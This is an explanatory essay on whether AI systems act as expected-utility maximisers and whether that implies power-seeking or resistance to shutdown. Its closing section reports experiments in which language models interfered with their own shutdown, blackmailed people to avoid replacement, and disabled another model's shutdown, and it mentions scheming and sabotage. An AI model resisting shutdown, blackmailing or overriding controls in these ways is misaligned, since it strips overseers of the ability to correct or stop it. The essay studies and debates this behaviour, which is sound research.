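Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed very similar when the questions were translated into six other languages, contained typos, had different option labels or came after long software engineering logs. The most disputed results are about trade-offs between lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries, fitted a curve of the form *a* ln(N) + *b* for each country, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American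 lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which later applied a similar method to newer models, puts the ratio between Nigerian and American lives in the original results at about 20.

Critics replied that a model might take the question to be about which news it would rather hear. Someone can be happier to hear that a Nigerian has survived a disease without thinking that Nigerian lives are worth more. One critic reran the experiment, specifying that the people in the other option would die. The differences between nationalities and religions became much smaller for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

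The researchers answered that they meant the question to be about news, and that the new wording describes different states of the world, which can have different utilities. They also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said the ratios moved much closer to 1 when the models could reason in writing first.

This answer preserves the claim that the choices are coherent, but it makes the utilities less useful for forecasting. If each wording has its own utilities, a forecaster has to know which wording a real situation resembles. A hospital that used GPT-4o to allocate beds would give it patient records and instructions, and the fitted ratios would be of very little help in predicting its recommendations.

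### From answers to actions

Economists have long known that people don't always do what they say they would prefer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by separating the principles they state in response to general prompts from the choices they make in detailed scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues describe their own method as mainly asking for stated preferences. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers have since turned more to choices in detailed scenarios.

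*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether the fitted utilities affect how well a model works. The researchers told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and in the other it was one from the bottom third of its ranking. Three other language models then judged which piece of work was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers also made other changes to the prompt for comparison:

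| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure, 51%, is indistinguishable from chance, so the utilities did not predict what the models would do when conditions changed. An ideal maximiser might also get 51%, because in three of the four kinds of outcome both versions promised to save lives, and a maximiser that loses nothing by writing well should do its best for either. But the models were evidently not doing their best, because the plea for effort improved their work. They also did no better when promised a preferred outcome than when promised none.

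The utilities may still predict other actions. The same study cites work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. This pattern isn't very surprising, because advice about donations is much closer to the original questions than translation quality is.

Small changes in context can alter a model's choices even when the options stay the same. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), researchers offered models a standard and a premium product, with cues that suggested either pleasure or practicality. Every model chose the premium product more often with the pleasure cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%, which might be sensible, since the description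 is evidence of what the buyer wants. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%, which is harder to explain with a utility function over products and money.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines how language models judge another person's preferences. The researchers describe what a person wants and ask a model about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in several ways. They then test whether one utility function, measured in dollars, could produce all the average answers. No such function exists if, for example, a model values one room at $200 and another at $150, but says the first is worth $80 more when asked to compare them. It would be hard to predict what an assistant like this would do from its answers to one type of question, and hard to trust it to make a booking.

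Most of these experiments involve a single choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses games with several rounds, in which a player's decisions affect its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the environment. The researchers fitted preferences to a model's answers outside the games and used them to predict its decisions in the final round, where they didn't need to know how far ahead the model plans because no rounds follow. The predictions were still inaccurate. The errors were most consistent for the model's own payoff, while those for the partner and the environment varied with the game and the model.

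This is again a test under changed conditions, and it is fairly lenient because it leaves out planning. Forecasting the earlier rounds would require knowing both the model's preferences and how it plans.

### A consistency score for shopping

Economists have a way to test for utility maximisation that doesn't involve asking anyone what they prefer. They vary prices and budgets and look at what people buy. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on each of two days:

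| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | What she buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 bananas | $9 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 bananas | $9 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $3 left over, which suggests that she prefers Monday's. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and had money left over, which suggests the opposite. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both choices.

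The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such patterns, including longer circles. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat states that some well-behaved utility function fits a set of purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly someone violates GARP. To calculate it, one counts a basket as affordable only if it costs less than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent, and lowers *e* until the contradictions disappear. Here that happens at 9/12, so her score is 0.75. Roughly, she could have been equally well off with 25% less money.

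A score of 1 normally means no violations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that a violation can still occur at that score when the basket the buyer turned down cost exactly as much as the one she bought.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this score to one of OpenAI's models, using 25 decisions in each of several domains. Mazeika and colleagues cite it among the evidence that language models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks. Models have changed a lot since then, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

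The index measures how well some utility function could fit past purchases, which is the least demanding kind of prediction. It also shows almost nothing about how the choices were made. A shopper who spends half her money on apples and half on bananas, whatever they cost, gets a perfect score. She buys exactly what she would if she were maximising the number of apples multiplied by the number of bananas, but she only has to divide her budget by two. A perfect score doesn't mean the choices are good either, because, as *Revealed Rationality* points out, a model could satisfy all the axioms with terrible beliefs and goals.

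### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A different line of research seems to contradict the finding that larger models are more coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

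Suppose a coding agent must write a program that passes a certain test, and it succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, its average is 0.8. Then bias² is 0.2² = 0.04, variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80%. An agent that fails every time has an error-incoherence of 0 because its failures are consistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. These tasks were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same task. Error-incoherence was again higher in the longer runs, although they were about as successful as the shorter ones.

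In my coding example, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so an agent that improves from 50% to 90% on a pass-or-fail test also goes from 50% to 90% error-incoherence. If two groups of runs succeed equally often, a difference in their error-incoherence can't come from a difference in average success.

Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose slightly on the hardest ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

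Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 left about 1/32 of it. But an agent can't do this with irreversible actions, such as deleting a file. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between long and short runs.

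Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They extrapolate from tasks with a known correct answer and from models that are, in some cases, now well over a year old. They also believe that the rewards in these tasks roughly matched what was intended. The researchers worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias (consistent error) will dominate as models improve.

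They didn't investigate the mechanism, but they suggest a reason for their results. A language model produces a long sequence of states, and very few of the possible systems of this kind optimise a fixed objective. (By Shah's construction every one of them maximises something, so this argument works only for objectives that someone names in advance.)

### Why both results can be true

Incoherent errors, as Hägele and colleagues measure them, are different from axiom violations. An agent that always picks Prague over Lyon, Lyon over Milan and Milan over Prague has circular preferences, which violate an axiom, but its choices do not vary. An agent that is indifferent between two answers that both look correct can flip a coin each time without violating any axiom, but if one of the answers is wrong, its errors will be highly incoherent by this measure.

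The two groups also treat randomness differently. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question 20 times and fit the resulting frequencies, so variation between answers becomes part of the utility model. The language model that picked the horse over the kayak 84% of the time fits their formula perfectly, even though it picks the kayak the other 16% of the time. If it makes each of the three choices once, there is about a 4% chance that those choices form a circle. Hägele and colleagues study this kind of variation, but they compare it with the correct answer rather than with the model's own preferences.

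A utility model can therefore be right about what an agent usually does and still be wrong about a particular run. That may be good enough for a shop with thousands of customers, but it is much less reassuring if the agent gets one chance to do something irreversible. Small variations can also add up in a task like fixing software, which can take dozens of steps, whereas choosing a letter takes only one.

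### Can the written reasoning settle it?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an observer could check it for signs that the model explicitly maximises expected utility. In the main tests of *Utility Engineering*, the models could answer only with a letter, so there was no written reasoning to check. Hägele and colleagues asked models for the probability that each answer was correct, but a model that can state a probability when asked doesn't necessarily use one when it decides.

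An explanation that comes after the answer is poor evidence of how the model reached it. One critic asked GPT-4o mini to choose between $30 for itself and saving a stranger's life, and then to explain its choice. In one run it took the money and wrote that this gave it a tangible benefit. In another it saved the life and wrote that the value of a life is immeasurable. Neither explanation contains any calculation, and both come too late to have caused the choice. (The researchers behind the original study disputed that it often takes the money, but they had also noticed models rationalising their choices afterwards.)

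A language model produces each word from the text so far, so reasoning that comes before the answer can affect it. The change in the exchange rates suggests that this sometimes happens, and that utilities fitted to quick answers may mispredict the same model when it reasons first. A transcript also records only one run. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time Hägele and colleagues asked it a question about being disconnected, so an observer who read only one response could easily mistake it for a settled view.

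Suppose a model has to choose between the two file repairs that illustrated Yudkowsky's prediction. It writes that they recover 5 and 6 files on average, so it will try the second. That looks like explicit maximisation. To test this, someone could change the 6 to a 4 and let the model continue from there. If it now chooses the first repair, it is probably using the numbers. If it still chooses the second, it may have corrected the altered number, or the calculation may never have affected its choice.

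## Whether resource-seeking and resistance to shutdown follow

An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't necessarily gather resources or resist being switched off. It will give up resources, or let people switch it off, if that gets it more of what it values, and the axioms of expected utility theory don't restrict what it values. Many arguments about AI risk infer resource-seeking and resistance to shutdown from the claim that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, but this inference needs further premises about the AI's utility function.

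Four premises do most of the work. An AI agent that keeps a medicine in stock, like the pharmacy's, shows what happens without each of them:

| Added premise | What the agent might be like if the premise is false |
|---|---|
| It scores only how the world turns out | It wants a full shelf, but also wants never to have interfered with its off switch |
| It cares about a large part of the world | It only ever considers which boxes to order |
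| It cares about the distant future | It wants a full shelf tomorrow and gains nothing by still running next week |
| Extra resources never stop being worth the cost | It wants 20 boxes and has no use for 20 more |

The usual defence of the last premise is that even an agent with a modest goal can use extra resources to make success more certain. Suppose the shelf will be full with probability 99.9%, and a second warehouse would raise this to 99.99%. If a full shelf has a utility of 1, the warehouse adds 0.0009 to expected utility. The agent will want it only if getting it lowers utility by less than that, and a single order from the cheaper supplier already lowers utility by 0.1. So the agent will seek extra resources only if their benefit is greater than the utility lost in getting them, including in any fight over them.

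### Two agents and one off switch

The first premise alone can reverse a prediction. Suppose the pharmacist wants to switch the agent off and do the ordering herself. The probability that the shelf will be full tomorrow is 0.90 if the agent lets her and 0.99 if it blocks her. One agent has a state utility of 1 for a full shelf and 0 otherwise. Another has a history utility that is the same but subtracts 0.5 if the agent blocked her.

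| | Expected utility of allowing shutdown | Expected utility of blocking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State utility | 0.90 | 0.99 | Blocks |
| History utility | 0.90 | 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 | Allows |

Both agents satisfy all four axioms, and nobody can money-pump either of them. The second agent's utility function also gives a definite prediction, unlike Shah's copied policy.

With a penalty of 0.5, the second agent would still block the switch if the pharmacist's own orders would fill the shelf only 30% of the time, since 0.49 is more than 0.30. A penalty of 2 would outweigh any difference in the state of the shelf, because a full shelf is never worth more than 1. An agent with this penalty still satisfies continuity, since it would accept a small enough risk of blocking the switch by accident. But the penalty applies only to the actions in its definition. If those include only blocking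 the switch, the agent may try to talk the pharmacist out of pressing it.

### A chess player that only makes legal moves

A blog post from May 2026 uses similar examples to argue that decision theory doesn't show that useful, powerful AI must be dangerous. One is a chess agent that considers only legal moves, so it will never hack its way out of the game or insult its opponent, even if that would help it win. Today's chess programs work like this, and they are far better than any human. Another is a trading agent that copies what a ruthless profit-maximiser would do if that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade.

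The post acknowledges a better argument for its opponents' view, one that doesn't rely on the theorems. They may simply expect that agents with preferences about the whole state of the world will be easier to train and more competitive, and will become common once AI systems do most AI research. The post accepts part of this. A developer can measure an AI trader's profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so it's easier to train for profit than for legality. One could train an unconstrained trader, then train a second one to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This very roughly doubles the cost of training, and it fails if the first trader is already too dangerous to train.

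The post predicts that leading developers will prefer constrained agents, because customers don't want an assistant that might do anything to reach its goal. But it warns that developers in a race might be unwilling to add the constraints. It also leaves open how anyone could tell whether an AI would still care about a constraint as it became more capable. According to the post, behavioural tests are good enough for current language models but not for much more advanced systems, whose internals should ideally be examined too.

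In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise find that coherence alone is little help in predicting which goals an AI will pursue. They suggest reasoning from how particular training methods and algorithms work, or from what will be economically competitive. They point out that most AI systems so far have been tools with a narrow scope. A route planner, for example, stops when it finds a route or runs out of time, and it can't prefer to keep running because it has no representation of its own existence.

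A general assistant's goals are harder to confine to individual tasks. Suppose it gets a utility of 0.9 from each coding request and 0.5 from each tax question, and adds these up over time. Even if it behaves well within each task, it has a reason to steer its user towards coding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that shutdown is an extreme case, since it puts the agent in a situation that yields no further utility.

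As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the kind of preferential gap that Thornley describes. The assistant would prefer some answers to a tax question over others, but have no preference between a day of tax questions and a day of coding, or between either of those and being switched off. It could then behave like an expected-utility maximiser within each task without being one overall. They say it is unclear how to train such preferences at scale.

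### Counting the ways to survive

Some arguments for power-seeking don't assume that the agent maximises anything. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that can end in three ways. The player goes left and dies to a ghost, or goes right and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possibilities:

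| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

A maximiser dies under two of these utility functions and survives under four. If a function gives the ghost the highest utility, swapping that utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival the better choice.

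Turner and Tadepalli generalise this to any decision process with an adjustable setting θ, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the process selects something from a set of outcomes A, and similarly for B. Suppose that whenever θ favours A, there are *n* ways to rearrange θ so that it favours B, and that different rearrangements never lead to the same new setting. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting,

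(number that favour B) ≥ *n* × (number that favour A)

In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2. The theorem covers processes that are nothing like a maximiser. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples chooses the ghost if its setting is 1 and a fruit if its setting is any number from 2 to 6. They call a process retargetable if changing its setting can redirect it in this way. The theorem does not cover a process that always chooses the ghost, because changing its setting has no effect.

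So an observer needs to know what the process's setting controls, but not whether the process calculates expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that going down the ladder is the only one that avoids death. If the setting determines where the player ends up, most settings lead the player down the ladder, because staying alive makes many more places reachable. If the setting directly determines the first move, most settings select one of the other four, and the player dies. Counting settings therefore gives opposite predictions depending on whether training has given an agent outcomes to pursue or habits to follow.

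Capability also affects whether changing an agent's reward changes its behaviour. An older learning algorithm never gets out of the game's first room, so no reward placed outside that room can change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and they think weak agents have been harmless partly because such agents can't learn the long series of actions needed to stay switched on.

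The paper does not claim to prove that people will build power-seeking AI. Its theorem counts reward settings, but developers don't pick their settings at random. A pharmacy that rewards its agent for a full shelf has chosen one setting out of a vast number, and how the agent would have behaved under the others matters little to the pharmacy.

### Wanting without a claim about what is inside

The next argument starts from a fact about difficult tasks instead of from random goals. In 2023, AI systems were bad at tasks like large, novel engineering projects, and they didn't seem to want much. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares claims that these were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he means behaviour that keeps heading for some outcome from many different starting points and despite obstacles. We wouldn't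 normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares argues that long projects run into surprises, so a system that completes them probably has to be good at working out what went wrong, finding a way around it and getting back on course. He makes no claim about the mechanism that produces this ability. If he is right, an AI that can run a pharmacy for years will "want" to keep the shelves full, in his sense of the word, and would probably treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

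In the comments on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that arguments about AI risk depend on a different kind of wanting, one that people can't control or test for, and that the post conflated the two. A system might be very good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" and equally good at answering the same question about Y, so people could change what it wants by changing the prompt.

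One reply was that reality is too unpredictable to plan a long project in advance. A chess program can't print all its moves before the game, so it has to keep running and respond to its opponent. But a person can ask the system again at every step. Another commenter imagined an AI that works on a six-month project while a human rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The project could succeed whether the AI wanted good ratings or nothing in particular.

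Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant every evening what to order, and together they keep the shelf full through strikes and shortages. By Soares's definition, the pharmacist and the assistant jointly want a full shelf. But the definition doesn't tell us whether the assistant will object if the pharmacist decides to stop using it, because the pharmacist might be the only one of the two who wants the shelf full. One of Soares's defenders in the discussion agreed that how far people will be able to see and control what an AI wants is a separate question. Christiano thought that more capable systems would be increasingly likely to want reward, or something that regularly came with reward in training.

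### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, resources and a few other things because these would help with almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. If a superintelligent AI wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would be irrational because it would delay the milk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice all the others for one. An AI could find power very useful and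 still decide against seizing it because that would disempower humanity.

Gallow then asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He gives every possible way the world could turn out a random desirability, without favouring any of them. Between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, he finds three biases: the agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its current desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. (In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) even deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

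The preferences for certainty and for later choices can conflict. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or stay on and do one of three things, which gives it four plans. If each plan leads to one known result, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent accepts shutdown with probability 25%. Suppose instead that each of the three plans for staying on is equally likely to lead to any of four results. The expected utility of each of these plans is then an average of four random numbers, which tends to be close to the middle and so is less often the highest. If the utilities of the results follow a bell curve, the probability of accepting shutdown rises to about 35%.

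In this example, the agent's chance of accepting shutdown never exceeds 50%, because even one plan for staying on has an even chance of being better. But if the alternative to seeking power is a quiet life with two predictable plans rather than shutdown, the agent could choose the quiet life up to 75% of the time, provided the results of seeking power are unpredictable enough. Gallow says he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a given real decision.

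Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for this. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position extends the range in every direction, as an all-purpose resource like money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

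Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent can only do nothing, which a living agent can also do, so with some idealisation, staying alive keeps every option that dying offers and adds more. This assumes that being switched off leads to the same outcome as staying on and doing nothing. In the decisions Gallow considers most realistic, different acts always lead to different outcomes, because the agent may care about which act it chose. Much of their disagreement about survival therefore seems to come from the first added premise, that the agent cares only about how things turn out and not how they came about.

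Most real options involve gaining some possibilities and losing others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

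| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 | Rules out the worst |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Raises the best |

Neither power is greater in a way that would let an observer predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney thinks convergence is more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to almost any maximiser. Convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it values.

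Tarsney also considers agents with preferences about their own actions. An agent could be so averse to seeking power that it never does. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is just as likely to be attracted to power, so such agents might still seek power more often than not.

Developers know something about the goals they train for. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI's goals. Knowing more could strengthen or weaken the case for power-seeking. An agent rewarded for success in projects that need a lot of resources may learn to gather them, while an agent penalised for gathering resources without permission may learn not to. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as states usually compete for power without wiping out their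 rivals.

### Models that avoided shutdown

The AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether language models would let people shut them down. The models had to solve a series of simple problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted it as resistance if a model interfered with the shutdown and went on solving problems. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of the first 100 runs.

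The researchers then explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown. Three of OpenAI's models still sometimes resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), a larger version of the study, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. The wording and placement of the prompt both had large effects.

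Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown had priority, the resistance disappeared. This result is better evidence for their explanation than the written reasoning is, because it shows that changing the instructions changes the model's behaviour.

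Palisade tried a stricter prompt that told models to accept shutdown even with the task unfinished, and to put this above any other instruction. *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* (Live Science) reports that such wording mostly reduced resistance, but that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. The researchers said that ambiguous instructions "can't be the whole explanation".

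Three explanations of the resistance lead to different predictions:

| What the model is doing | If shutdown clearly has priority | If it has no task to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to keep running for its own sake | Resists | Resists |
| Trying to finish its task, even against instructions | Resists | Complies |
| Trying to follow instructions, but taking the task as the main one | Complies | Complies |

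Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour fits the last row. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post about the DeepMind analysis, reports that models accepted shutdown every time in simple scenarios where shutdown didn't conflict with a goal. This counts against the first row, although a model that wanted to keep running might also comply to look safe. Grok 4's behaviour fits the second row better than the last. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions. That is odd if the models were simply following the most authoritative instruction.

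The same explanation may not hold for every model, and an as-if description of the first tests wouldn't have distinguished these three. The description "it acts as if it valued finished problems" fits both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro before the clarification. Someone who relied on it would have wrongly expected Gemini to keep resisting shutdown afterward.

Some readers thought the DeepMind result missed the point. They argued that even a model that only wants to finish its current task resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing, and that instrumental convergence predicts this reasoning for any goal. One commenter on Palisade's report called such resistance a short-sighted precursor of self-preservation and expected a gradual transition from one to the other. Others saw evidence that a model protects a particular task, but not that it has come to protect itself in general. One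 suggested giving a model a goal through fine-tuning instead of the prompt, then testing whether it resists shutdown when it has no conflicting instructions.

Later tests are harder to explain by the wording of the prompt. In Anthropic's experiments, models sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. According to the post about the DeepMind analysis, some did this when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them, and explicit safety warnings didn't reliably prevent it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good interactions. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts didn't stress the importance of finishing a task.

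This behaviour doesn't clearly fit any of the three explanations, since the model was protecting neither itself nor, apparently, a task the prompt emphasised. It might have been imitating loyalty in human writing, or treating the other model as useful. Fortune also reports a Google DeepMind study in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The DeepMind researchers said companies hardly ever use such language in their prompts. The two studies tested different behaviour, so both results could be right.

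*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people may draw from such experiments: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, some future systems will resist it unless developers intervene, and some of those will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. The paper accepts that the experiments suggest the first claim but questions whether they support the third. It also argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A model that keeps solving simple problems after someone tries to stop it gives up very little by continuing, and may never have considered whether to give up more.
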